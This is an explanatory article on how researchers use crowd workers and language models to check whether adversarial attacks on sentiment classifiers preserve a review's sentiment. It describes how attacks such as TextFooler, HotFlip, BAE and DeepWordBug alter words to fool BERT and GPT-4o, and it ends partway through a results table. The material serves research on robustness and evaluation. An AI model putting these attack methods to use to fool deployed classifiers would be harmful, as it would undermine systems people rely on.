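# Human evaluation of adversarial text: testing with crowd workers whether attacks preserve the original sentiment

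## Adversarial text and the requirement that sentiment be preserved

Human evaluation of adversarial text checks attacks on text classifiers by having people read the altered text. The attacks discussed here target sentiment classifiers, which label a text, typically a customer's review, as positive or negative. An attack changes a few words or letters of the review until the label flips. The flip exposes a fault in the classifier only if people still find the same opinion in the altered review. To find out, researchers ask crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online, to judge the sentiment of the altered reviews.

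Developers train a sentiment classifier on reviews whose sentiment they know, often from the star rating. The classifier then gives each new review a score, which measures confidence in one label or the other and determines the label. Most attacks work by shifting that score.

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks, includes the example review "the acting is amateurish", which a classifier correctly labelled negative with 63.7% confidence. A typical word-substitution attack replaces words one by one until the classifier's answer changes. It would start by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the confidence in "negative" drops. It would skip "the" and "is", since replacing such words breaks the grammar. Of the two remaining words, "amateurish" presumably matters more than "acting", so the attack would begin there. It would collect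 possible replacements, try each one on the classifier, and stop if one changed the answer. If none did, it would keep the replacement that lowered the confidence most and move on to "acting".

Whether an attack preserves the sentiment depends on the replacements it makes. In TCAB, the word-substitution attack IGA produced "the acting is enthusiastic", which the classifier labelled positive with 62.3% confidence. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, produced "the acting is aateurish", labelled positive with 91.2% confidence. Both texts are adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the classifier labelled the original correctly but gives the altered text a label that is wrong for the original. Readers of "aateurish" will notice a typo but still learn that the acting was bad. The word "enthusiastic" tells them roughly the opposite, so the classifier's new label is correct.

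### The attacks that recur

A few attacks recur across the human studies. They differ in how much access to the target classifier they need and in where their replacement words come from.

HotFlip (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) is a white-box attack, meaning it needs the classifier's internal parameters. It uses the gradient of the classifier's loss (its measure of error) to estimate, from a single pass, which swap of one character or word would raise the loss most. For word swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to be the same part of speech and to have similar embeddings, the lists of numbers the classifier uses to represent words. Under these rules, the attack produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test reviews the classifier had labelled correctly.

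TYC, also a white-box attack, is named after Tsai, Yang and Chen, who introduced it in *Adversarial Attack on Sentiment Classification* (2019). Its "Global Search" version slightly shifts the embedding of every word in the direction that changes the classifier's score. It then finds the real word nearest to each shifted embedding and substitutes these words into the review, starting where the shift was largest.

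TextFooler is a black-box attack because it uses only the model's confidence scores for the texts it submits. As described in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), it ranks words by the deletion test above, then takes up to 50 near-synonyms for each from an embedding built for finding synonyms. Each candidate must match the original word's part of speech and keep the sentence's similarity to the original above a threshold. Among the candidates that change the model's answer, TextFooler keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original.

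*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gets its candidate words from BERT, a language model that can fill in a blank. The attack hides a word, or inserts a blank beside it, and BERT predicts words for the blank. BERT is useful for this because its predictions fit the context well, but they can change the meaning. For "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good". BAE therefore discards candidates that push a sentence-similarity score below 0.8.

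DeepWordBug, from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), represents the typo attacks. It scores words for importance and then swaps, replaces, drops or adds a letter in the top-ranked ones, so that "heart" becomes "herat". Because "herat" is not in a word-based classifier's fixed dictionary, the classifier treats it as unknown and loses whatever evidence the original word carried, while a human reader hardly slows down. Spell-checkers often catch such changes, as *RTD-Guard* (2026) points out in explaining why it tests only word-level attacks. TextFooler and BAE, by contrast, are still the standard baselines according to *destroR* (2025).

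The differences are easy to see when several attacks are applied to the same text. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) includes a complaint that begins "unresonable and hard to deal with!" (the misspelling is the reviewer's). Three attacks altered this text, and all three results fooled the same classifier. TextFooler changed "hard" to "tough". HotFlip changed the same word to "ginko", so this version of HotFlip evidently had looser similarity rules than the original. TYC produced "homeschoolers and tantrumming to marker with!"

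### Why one word can reverse a review

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition, where nobody had to worry much about whether people still saw the same thing. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives a simple recipe. Add to the image

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $J$ is the classifier's loss for the image $x$ with correct label $y$, $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, and $\epsilon$ is a very small number. In other words, nudge every pixel value up or down by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction increases the error. In the best-known illustration the original is a panda. To a person the altered picture is still a panda, while the classifier's answer is "gibbon". Keeping the change small is enough to keep the label, because pixel values are continuous and people don't notice a slight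 shift in all of them.

Gao and colleagues point out that the distance measures used to limit changes to an image have no natural counterpart for text. No word is a thousandth of the way from "good" to "bad", for instance. One can count edits, but replacing "good" with "great" counts the same as replacing it with "bad". Sentiment also tends to depend on very few words, so inserting "not" can be enough to reverse a sentence's sentiment.

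The way attacks choose replacement words makes this worse. Embeddings place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, as opposites do. Xu and colleagues (2021) note that "cheap" and "pricey" are highly similar in ordinary embeddings. A search among nearby words will therefore find antonyms as well as synonyms, and it keeps whichever replacements change the classifier's score. If the classifier is accurate, the replacements that change its score most will often change a person's judgment too, so an attack is likely to reverse the sentiment unless something prevents it.

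This is why Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, the study that did most to set up the crowd-worker test, proposed four criteria for a good adversarial example in text:

- (a) it fools the target classifier;
- (b) it is similar to the original;
- (c) it is fluent, or natural;
- (d) it preserves the original label.

For images, the usual criteria are (a) and (b), because an image that satisfies (b) also satisfies (d). A text can satisfy some of the four criteria and fail others. "The acting is enthusiastic" differs from its original by one word and reads well, so it satisfies (c), and also (b) if closeness is measured by counting changed words, but it fails (d). "The acting is aateurish" keeps its label but is poor English. Xu and colleagues observe that without (d) the task would be trivial, since an attack could simply replace "amazing" with "awful".

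Criterion (d) is also looser than (b) in one respect. Changing "the food was great" to "the parking was great" changes what the review is about but leaves it positive. Jin and colleagues make a related point in discussing their own errors. A changed word may not affect a review's overall sentiment, but in textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), changing "kid" to "girl" can change the correct answer.

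### The formal requirement and three outcomes

Let $x$ be the original review and $y$ its reference label, usually the one in the dataset. Let $x'$ be the altered review, $f$ the target classifier, and $h$ the answer people give when asked for the sentiment. An attack starts from a review that the classifier gets right, so $f(x) = y$. The altered review is a valid adversarial example if

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad h(x') = y.$$

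The program running the attack can check the first condition after every substitution. It has no access to $h$, but it can use a computable substitute for the second condition. The formal definition in Jin and colleagues does this by requiring that $f(x') \neq f(x)$ and that a similarity score between $x'$ and $x$ be at least some threshold $\epsilon$. The same paper lists "human prediction consistency" first among the properties an attack ought to have, but the formula does not include it. Tsai and colleagues instead define a change to a text as imperceptible if a human can still classify the text correctly.

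People's answers to $x'$ can come out in three ways.

The sentiment is preserved when $h(x') = y$. In that case the attack has succeeded, because the classifier has made a mistake that a reader would not make.

An attack reverses the sentiment when people read the opposite of $y$ in $x'$. With only two labels, $f(x') \neq y$ means that the classifier's answer is also the opposite of $y$, so the classifier agrees with readers and has made no error. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie", after which they expect a model to give a different label.

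A text's sentiment is unclear when readers can't tell what it is. TYC's "homeschoolers and tantrumming" is an obvious candidate, and some of the volunteers who read the output of Tsai and colleagues' "Greedy Search" baseline reported that they could not tell the sentiment. These texts are awkward to score because they have no right answer for the classifier to miss. Giving a confident label to near-nonsense may well be a defect in the classifier, but it isn't the defect that the attack claims to expose.

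A bare count of flipped answers lumps the three together.

### How many successes are valid

The headline figure for an attack is nearly always its attack success rate, the share of attacked texts on which the classifier's answer changes. The preservation rate is the share of those successes whose sentiment people judge to be preserved. The share of attacked texts that end up as valid adversarial examples is the product:

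$$\text{valid success rate} = \text{attack success rate} \times \text{preservation rate}.$$

Suppose an attack runs on 1,000 reviews that the classifier labels correctly and succeeds on 90% of them, producing 900 adversarial examples. If people judge the sentiment preserved in 60% of those, 540 are valid, or 54% of the reviews attacked. In the other 360, the sentiment is reversed or unclear. A 60% preservation rate is realistic, since measured rates range from about 50% to above 90%.

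The product can also change which attack looks better. A more cautious attack that succeeds on only 65% of reviews but preserves the sentiment in 90% of its successes has a valid success rate of 58.5%, which is higher than that of the attack with the 90% headline success rate.

Papers often report accuracy before and after an attack instead of a success rate, but the drop in accuracy is not the success rate. Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 movie-review sentences, and BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, a drop of 74.5 percentage points. BERT classified 860 sentences correctly before the attack and 115 after it, so the attack flipped 745 of 860, a success rate of about 87%.

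The other mistake is to combine rates from different experiments. A preservation rate applies only to the attack, classifier and texts it was measured on. Jin and colleagues asked people to judge movie-review sentences altered to fool an older kind of neural network, WordLSTM, rather than BERT. TextFooler cut WordLSTM's accuracy from 80.7% to 3.1%, a success rate of about 96%, which is the rate to multiply by the human result.

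### The reviews and the readers

Most of the texts come from four collections of English reviews. Yelp reviews cover restaurants and other businesses. Researchers usually label reviews with four or five stars positive and those with one or two negative, and drop those with three. Rotten Tomatoes, which many papers call MR, contains 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences from movie reviews, each around 20 words long. SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, also contains short passages from movie reviews. IMDb contains 50,000 full movie reviews, which average more than 200 words. An attack therefore has far more places to make changes, and readers have far more context for working out the sentiment.

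The readers come mostly from crowdsourcing platforms. Ebrahimi and colleagues and Asthana and colleagues recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anyone can post small paid tasks. Figure Eight was a similar service with built-in tools for testing workers, and Xu and colleagues used it in 2020. For their 2021 paper they used Appen, another commercial annotation platform. Some studies don't use a platform. *LBA* (2026), which introduces an attack and tests it against BERT on Rotten Tomatoes and IMDb, had ten volunteers label the sentiment.

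## What automatic metrics measure, and whether language models can judge sentiment instead

Recruiting readers takes money and time, so papers on attacks usually also report scores that a program can compute from the original and altered texts. Common scores measure word overlap, the similarity of sentence vectors, and fluency. Xu and colleagues used all of these in 2020 but had people judge whether the label was preserved, calling this "inherently a human decision".

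Two altered versions of the review "the acting is amateurish" fooled the classifier. One replaces "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which reverses the sentiment. The other, "the acting is amateirish", contains a typo, and Asthana and colleagues attribute it to an attack called Pruthi. A metric that could replace human readers would have to score the typo well and the reversal badly.

### Word overlap

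BLEU comes from machine translation, where it grades a program's output against a human translation. Applied to attacks, it takes the altered text and the original and measures how many word sequences they share:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot \left(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the altered text's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the original, $c$ is the length of the altered text and $r$ is the length of the original. The first factor lowers the score when the altered text is shorter than the original. The score lies between 0 and 1.

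Replacing one word with another leaves the length alone, so in the example the first factor is 1. Of the four words in "the acting is amateirish", three match the original. Two of the three word pairs match, and one of the two triples. The single four-word sequence doesn't match, which makes $p_4$ and therefore the whole score zero. Very short texts often cause this problem, and one remedy is to stop at triples:

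$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

"The acting is enthusiastic" has the same matches and also scores 0.63. BLEU falls because "amateurish" is missing, regardless of which word replaced it.

Longer reviews make the score higher but no more informative. Reviews in the shorter of the two Yelp sets that Xu and colleagues used average 34 words. In a review of that length, replacing one word in the middle with a word that doesn't occur elsewhere in the review gives a BLEU score of about 0.92, whether "great" becomes "good" or "awful". A faithful rewording of the example, such as "her performance was clumsy", shares no words with the original and scores 0.

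Counting changed letters instead of words would separate the two altered texts, since "amateirish" differs from the original by one letter and "enthusiastic" by many. But this works only because "enthusiastic" happens to be spelled very differently. A small edit can also reverse a word's meaning, as when removing two letters turns "illegal" into "legal".

### Sentence similarity

Sentence encoders are supposed to capture meaning as well as wording. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), the one most attack papers use, is a neural network that turns a text into a vector of 512 numbers. If $u$ is the vector for the original and $v$ the vector for the altered text, their cosine similarity is

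$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. TextFooler applies a threshold to this score during its search, and many papers report its average over an attack's successful examples.

Similarity scores follow human judgment fairly well on ordinary sentence pairs. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) cites a correlation of 0.78 between USE similarity and people's ratings on a standard benchmark, and 0.87 for a BERT-based encoder. But the paired sentences in such benchmarks often use quite different words, whereas an attacked text repeats nearly all the words of its original.

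Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, tested 60 sentence encoders on small changes to 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments. They changed one word in each sentence to a synonym, an antonym, a typo or an unrelated word that fits the gap, and they also negated each sentence. The scores depended mainly on the encoder's training data. Encoders trained to match questions with answers gave a sentence and its negation high similarity, presumably because a negated answer still answers the question. The same encoders scored typos as less similar to the original than synonyms, although people easily understand a word with a typo. Encoders trained mostly on paraphrases, with contradictions as counterexamples, were very sensitive to negations and antonyms. Encoders trained on a much larger mixture, of which only 0.24% was data containing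 contradictions, lacked this sensitivity. Most of them scored a sentence as more similar to its negation than to a version with one word replaced by a synonym.

Newer encoders have similar trouble. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated almost identical in meaning. Eight of nine encoders rated the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave a tie. This example was unusually bad. Over a large set of close paraphrases, the encoders scored the paraphrase above the negation 77% of the time.

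One problem is that the score reflects wording as well as meaning. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same. One such check flagged none of 56 edits that changed the meaning. It passed the change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" with a similarity of 0.96. In natural writing, reversing an instruction takes a word or two, while paraphrasing it changes nearly all the words, so a score that depends on wording will give the reversal a higher similarity.

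Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. This is closer to a word-substitution attack, where both good and bad replacements leave most of the text unchanged. The two best encoders gave the paraphrase the higher score in 79% to 90% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The test used only ten pairs of each kind, but it suggests that a good encoder carries some information about reversals. It is harder to turn that information into a fixed threshold, because the best cut-off for heavily overlapping texts differed from the best one for lightly overlapping texts by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the encoder and task. If an attack changes two words in one review and ten in another, the two reviews would probably need different thresholds.

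The results in *LBA* allow a rough comparison between USE similarity and the answers of human readers. On Rotten Tomatoes, the average similarity was 0.75 for an attack called HLA and 0.87 for LBA, and volunteers gave 62.8% and 70.4% of the texts their reference label. On IMDb, the average similarity was 0.85 for HLA and 0.90 for another attack, HQA-Attack, and the volunteers' figures were 64.4% and 88.3%. The more similar texts did better on both datasets, but the human rate rose by 24 percentage points on IMDb and only 8 on Rotten Tomatoes, even though similarity rose less on IMDb. The volunteers read only 50 texts per attack and dataset, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the similarity scores were not enough to work out the human rates.

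### Antonyms and counter-fitted embeddings

Many attacks test the similarity of individual words as well as whole sentences. Ordinary word embeddings are poorly suited to comparing words because they place opposites such as "cheap" and "pricey" close together.

Counter-fitting repairs such embeddings after training. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) introduced the method, using 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs that covered a vocabulary of about 76,000 words. The method pulls the vectors of listed synonyms together and pushes those of listed antonyms apart. It also keeps each word near its old neighbours, so that the rest of the embedding stays roughly as it was. On SimLex-999, which compares embeddings with human ratings of word similarity, one widely used embedding improved from 0.41 to 0.52 after counter-fitting with only the antonyms from the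 dictionary WordNet.

TextFooler takes its near-synonyms from this kind of embedding. The embedding makes a swap of "good" for "bad" much less likely, but it pushes apart only listed antonyms, and most word pairs that reverse sentiment aren't dictionary antonyms. For example, no thesaurus lists "amateurish" and "enthusiastic" as opposites, but swapping one for the other reverses a review because one is an insult and the other is praise.

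TextFooler's output contains many such cases. Morris and colleagues give one in which "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In others, a film that was "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and "beautifully articulated" portrayals became "terribly jointed". The last change may have occurred because "terribly" and "beautifully" can both serve as intensifiers, and an embedding with one vector per word doesn't separate that use from their other meanings.

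### Fluency and grammar

Fluency scores ask how natural the altered text is. The one that Xu and colleagues used starts from $P(s)$, the probability that a language model called XLNet assigns to a sentence $s$. Since every additional word lowers this probability, they adjusted for length:

$$\text{acceptability}(s) = \frac{\log P(s)}{\left(\dfrac{5 + |s|}{5 + 1}\right)^{0.8}}$$

The length $|s|$ is the number of words, or of the pieces the model splits them into. The divisor is 1.38 for a sentence of four words and 4.47 for one of 34. The final metric is the difference between the altered text's score and the original's.

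Suppose, using invented numbers, that $\log P$ is −28 for the original, −25 for "the acting is enthusiastic" and −35 for "the acting is amateirish". If all three are treated as four words long, the reversal raises acceptability by about 2 and the typo lowers it by about 5. The real values would differ but should fall in the same order, because "enthusiastic" is a common word and "amateirish" isn't a word. So the metric gives a higher score to the text that reverses the sentiment than to the one with the typo. Perplexity, another popular fluency score, is computed from the same kind of probability and has the same limitation.

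Grammar checkers look for mistakes directly. Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules. In half of TextFooler's successful attacks, it found more errors in the altered text than in the original, though this count may be too low. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people sentiment texts altered by nine word-based attacks. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, but people who saw an altered text beside its original said the attack had added errors in 40.6% of cases.

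The two figures measure slightly different things, since LanguageTool counted all errors and people counted only those the attack had added. That should have made the human figure lower, so the real gap may be wider. When people saw the altered text alone, they reported errors in 38.9% of texts, but this figure looks unreliable. The CLARE attack had the highest error rate on this question but the lowest rate of added errors, and BERTAttack had the reverse. People also seemed to find fewer errors when an attack had changed more words. They had been asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors, and a mix-up between "yes" and "no" in the analysis would explain all of these results. The question about added errors doesn't have this problem.

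The gap probably arises because a rule-based checker looks for known patterns. It will catch "a grates, lanky flick", but "surprisingly sappy motorbike" breaks no rule. A reader who finds that phrase wrong may well report it as bad grammar. The gap matters less for judging sentiment, because even a perfect grammar checker would pass "the acting is enthusiastic".

### Tightening the thresholds with human ratings

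A metric that can't replace people might still be useful if people choose its threshold. Morris and colleagues tried this with TextFooler. They first showed workers on Mechanical Turk an original text and its altered version, and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the minimum for an acceptable example. TextFooler's successful examples averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70.

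Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that would bring the ratings up to 4. Workers rated pairs of words on whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Based on the answers, the researchers raised the minimum cosine similarity between swapped words from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. They then generated examples at five thresholds for sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples per threshold. They chose 0.98, the level at which workers on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. This threshold applies to a BERT-based encoder and can't simply be carried over to USE. They also made the attack reject any replacement that introduced an error LanguageTool could find.

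The stricter attack, called TFAdjusted, used the same search as TextFooler. Against BERT, it gave these results:

| Reviews | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Nearly all of the drop came from the similarity thresholds. On Rotten Tomatoes, the success rate rose to 52.9% without the word threshold and to 28.7% without the sentence threshold, but only to 11.6% without the grammar check.

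The table does not show that about seven in eight of TextFooler's successes on Rotten Tomatoes were invalid, because people rated meaning, which is a stricter standard than sentiment, and a threshold strict enough to remove most bad examples will also remove good ones. In one of the ten attempts that Morris and colleagues print, TextFooler changed "a fascinating, riveting story" to "a fascinating, scintillating story" and "send it" to "dispatched it". The sentiment survives, but TFAdjusted found no acceptable way to attack that review. Some very mild changes did pass the stricter threshold and fool BERT. In one, replacing "film" with "films" in "skip the film" turned a negative prediction positive.

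So thresholds can improve an attack's output on average, but only by discarding many examples. They don't identify which of the remaining texts are valid, and setting them for a new attack or encoder requires new ratings.

Similarity scores trained to predict human ratings have not removed the need for human judges either. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry to a competition for attacks that preserve meaning, where the automatic score came from one such model, BLEURT. The automatic scores were far higher than the manual ones, and human judges found the meaning preserved in only 11% of the examples. For another team's attack, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that the judges found the meaning preserved in 7% of examples, changed in 63%, and the text nonsensical in 30%. That team partly blames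 language models that filled gaps with antonyms. The judges read texts from a fact-checking dataset, where changing a single name or number can make a different claim, so attacks would probably preserve sentiment more often. But because of this experience, at least one later project, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), had people compare its attacks.

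### A second classifier as the judge

Unlike the metrics discussed so far, a second sentiment classifier produces a sentiment label, so one could run it on the altered texts and count how often its label matches the reference label.

If the second classifier agrees with the target classifier against the reference label, either the attack has reversed the sentiment or it has fooled both classifiers. The result doesn't show which, although the check is meant to separate these two cases. Classifiers trained on similar reviews tend to rely on the same words, and attacks made for one often work on another. A second word-based classifier might lack "amateirish" in its dictionary, just as the first did, and label the comment on the acting positive for the same reason.

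If the second classifier gives the reference label, that is better evidence that the attack preserved the sentiment, but not proof. A two-label classifier must output "positive" or "negative" even for incoherent text, so it can't mark the sentiment as unclear, and its label may match the reference by chance.

Such models can also fail badly when they check other properties of attacked text. Xu and colleagues first tried to measure fluency with a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but dropped it because it rated nearly incoherent sentences as very acceptable. Frias replaced cosine similarity with a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This model scored 0.83 at telling faithful rewrites from unfaithful ones on one set of texts, but only 0.53 on a set written separately, where 0.5 is chance. A check that works on the texts used to develop it may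 therefore fail on a new attack.

### Language models as judges

A large language model avoids some of these problems. It is trained on far more than movie reviews, it can answer "unclear", and researchers can give it the same instructions as a crowd worker. It is also cheaper than human raters. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), Chiang and Lee paid an English teacher $140 to rate 200 stories and less than $5 to have a model do the same job.

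The same study compared human and ChatGPT ratings of attacked text. Chiang and Lee took 100 successful examples from each of three attacks on a BERT classifier of news titles: TextFooler, BAE and PWWS, which also substitutes synonyms. Three English teachers and ChatGPT used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate how fluent each title was and how well the altered title preserved the original's meaning. To check that ChatGPT understood the task, Chiang and Lee also gave it pairs of identical titles, and it rated every pair 5.

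| Attack | Meaning, teachers | Meaning, ChatGPT | Fluency, teachers | Fluency, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.88 | 2.06 | 2.17 | 2.12 |
| PWWS | 1.85 | 2.49 | 2.16 | 2.42 |
| BAE | 3.02 | 3.71 | 3.01 | 3.71 |

Human raters and ChatGPT both ranked BAE clearly first, and both rated the altered titles as much less fluent than the originals. ChatGPT was more lenient than the human raters in five of the six comparisons, by up to 0.7 points. This leniency hardly affects the ranking of attacks, but it would inflate a preservation rate, because ChatGPT would pass some texts that people would reject.

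These averages don't show whether ChatGPT and the teachers gave the same titles low ratings. Chiang and Lee checked for this kind of agreement on their other task, rating stories, with a different model. The rank correlation between that model and the teachers was positive but modest, from 0.12 for grammar to 0.43 for relevance. The teachers also agreed only weakly with one another on grammar, so part of the disagreement between the model and the teachers comes from the question itself.

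More recent work has put the sentiment question itself to a language model. *LBA* gave GPT-4o altered texts that had fooled BERT, asked for their sentiment, and counted how often the answer matched the reference label. On the original texts, GPT-4o gave the reference label in 91.5% of cases for Rotten Tomatoes and 93.3% for IMDb. For altered texts, its rates can be set beside those of the ten volunteers:

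| Attack | Rotten Tomatoes, people | Rotten Tomatoes, GPT-4o | IMDb, people | IMDb, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 62.8% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 61.0% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.0% | 66.1% | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| LeapAttack | 67.5% | 65.5% | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 65.2% | 62.4% | 88.3% | 89.3% |
| LBA | 70.4% | 66.2% | 90.6% | 91.9% |

No pair of rates differs by more than about four points, which is closer than BLEU or cosine similarity could get. GPT-4o also reproduced the gap between HLA and the other attacks on IMDb.

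One weakness of the comparison is that GPT-4o and the volunteers judged different texts. GPT-4o's texts came from attacks that could query BERT only 50 times per text on Rotten Tomatoes and 400 times on IMDb, while the volunteers' texts came from attacks allowed about twice as many queries. More queries let an attack find smaller changes, so the volunteers' texts were slightly easier to judge.

The other weakness is that equal rates don't imply the same judgments on individual texts. Suppose people and a model each find the sentiment preserved in 66 of the same 100 texts. They might agree on all 100, or on as few as 32. If their answers were unrelated, they would still agree on about 55. Equal rates may be enough for a researcher who wants only the overall rate, as long as the errors cancel out for every attack. But picking out the valid examples requires agreement text by text, which neither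 *LBA* nor Chiang and Lee report for attacked text.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) measured how often people agree with a model's sentiment and emotion labels on ordinary text. Two people checked the labels for 40 short texts. They agreed with the model on 70% to 80% of labels, about as often as they agreed with each other. They had seen the model's labels first, which may have swayed them, but agreement fell only slightly when the researchers hid the labels. When people disagree with each other this often, we shouldn't expect a model to agree with any one of them much more often.

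*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests preservation more directly. One person and GPT-4o mini each judged whether rewritten texts kept the original event and sentiment. The researchers examined eight cases in which the person judged that both were preserved and the model did not. In some, the model had mixed up the rewrites, and in others it was too quick to report a change. This strictness is the opposite of ChatGPT's leniency in 2023, so the direction of a model's bias apparently can't be assumed in advance. The researchers kept the person's answers as the main check and the model's as a secondary one.

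Some researchers see a language model as the more trustworthy judge. *Q-FAKER* (2025) had ChatGPT assess the quality of its altered texts, citing concerns about the fairness of human annotators. It still asked four people to label the texts and rate their meaning and naturalness. People do get tired and careless, and crowd workers may submit a chatbot's judgment instead of their own.

The main objection to using a language model as the judge is that the altered text may fool it too. *LBA* tested this by attacking language models directly, and the results suggest that GPT-4o (the paper lists a "mini" version) would be an unreliable judge. The attacks changed its answer on 71.7% of the Rotten Tomatoes sentences within 50 queries per text, and on 50.7% of the Yelp reviews within 200.

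These percentages probably overstate the danger, though. To fool GPT-4o on Rotten Tomatoes, LBA had to change about 20% of the words and the other attacks about a third, compared with 14% for LBA against BERT under the same query limit. Changing so many words may have changed the sentiment of many texts, in which case GPT-4o was right to change its answer, but nobody asked people to rate these texts. The attacks also searched specifically for texts that change GPT-4o's answer, whereas a judge normally sees texts selected because they fooled another model.

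*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) offers some evidence that an attack on one model can also mislead a judge it didn't target. The study used TextFooler and DeepWordBug to alter answers to questions until a smaller model, ModernBERT, changed its prediction about them. GPT-4o, which had no part in the attack, then did worse on every measure at judging the answers. But the task was to assess the quality of long answers, and some of the alterations may have made the answers worse, so the result doesn't apply directly to judging sentiment.

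GPT-4o dates from 2024, and stronger models may well understand more of the altered texts. They should easily handle a typo like "amateirish". Texts such as "surprisingly sappy motorbike" are harder because it isn't obvious what a reader would answer, and a model's greater capability doesn't settle that. The preservation rate depends on what people read in the text, so the only way to find out whether a model predicts it is to ask people about the same texts.

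## The 2020 study that asked crowd workers about sentiment

In 2020 Xu and colleagues scored six attacks on sentiment classifiers with automatic metrics, then paid workers on Figure Eight to read some of the altered reviews. They wanted to check that the metrics worked and to measure whether the attacks preserved the reviews' original sentiment.

### Three attacks at matched strength

Three of the six attacks, FGM, FGVM and DeepFool, shift the embedding of every word and then replace the word with the real word nearest to the shifted embedding. Much of their output was incoherent. The workers read only texts from TYC, HotFlip and TextFooler, the three attacks that had done best on the metrics.

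The target classifier, BiLSTM+A, processes a review forwards and backwards, then weights some words more heavily than others. Xu and colleagues found high weights on words such as "awesome" and "disappointed". They trained the classifier on about 407,000 Yelp reviews of at most 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks) each, and it labelled 96.8% of the test reviews correctly.

An attack allowed to change more words fools the classifier more often but also does more damage to the text, so a comparison is fair only if the attacks succeed about equally often. Xu and colleagues therefore tuned each attack until the classifier's accuracy fell to roughly 90% in a weak setting and roughly 70% in a strong one. For HotFlip and TextFooler, they capped the number of replaced words, with caps ranging from one to seven. HotFlip's weak setting allowed one replacement, which lowered accuracy to 92.5%. TextFooler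 has no weak setting because one replacement already lowered accuracy by ten percentage points, which left five conditions in total.

Even in the strong setting, the workers judged texts from attacks running well below full strength. That setting left the classifier with an accuracy of 74% to 75%, which is an attack success rate of 22% to 24%. Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler at a success rate of 93% on Yelp reviews, though against BERT. Most of Xu and colleagues' attacks could have lowered accuracy to 30% or less, but the texts became far worse.

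Xu and colleagues drew 50 reviews from each condition, 25 that the attack had switched from positive to negative and 25 from negative to positive. They added 50 unaltered reviews as a baseline. Workers had to come from one of four English-speaking countries, pass a qualification quiz, and stay at least 80% accurate on control questions hidden among the texts.

The workers answered three questions:

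- "Is snippet B a good paraphrase of snippet A?" (yes, somewhat yes, no)
- "How natural does the text read?" (very unnatural, somewhat natural, natural)
- "What is the sentiment of the text?" (positive, negative, cannot tell)

For the paraphrase question, workers saw the original and altered reviews together. For the other two questions, including the one about sentiment, they saw only one text, so they weren't asked to compare it with the original.

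### What the workers answered

The table gives the answers to the sentiment question. The success rates follow from the accuracies that Xu and colleagues report.

| Texts | Attack success rate | Same sentiment as original | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| HotFlip, weak | 4% | 44% | 40% | 16% |
| TYC, weak | 5% | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| TextFooler, strong | 24% | 69% | 21% | 10% |
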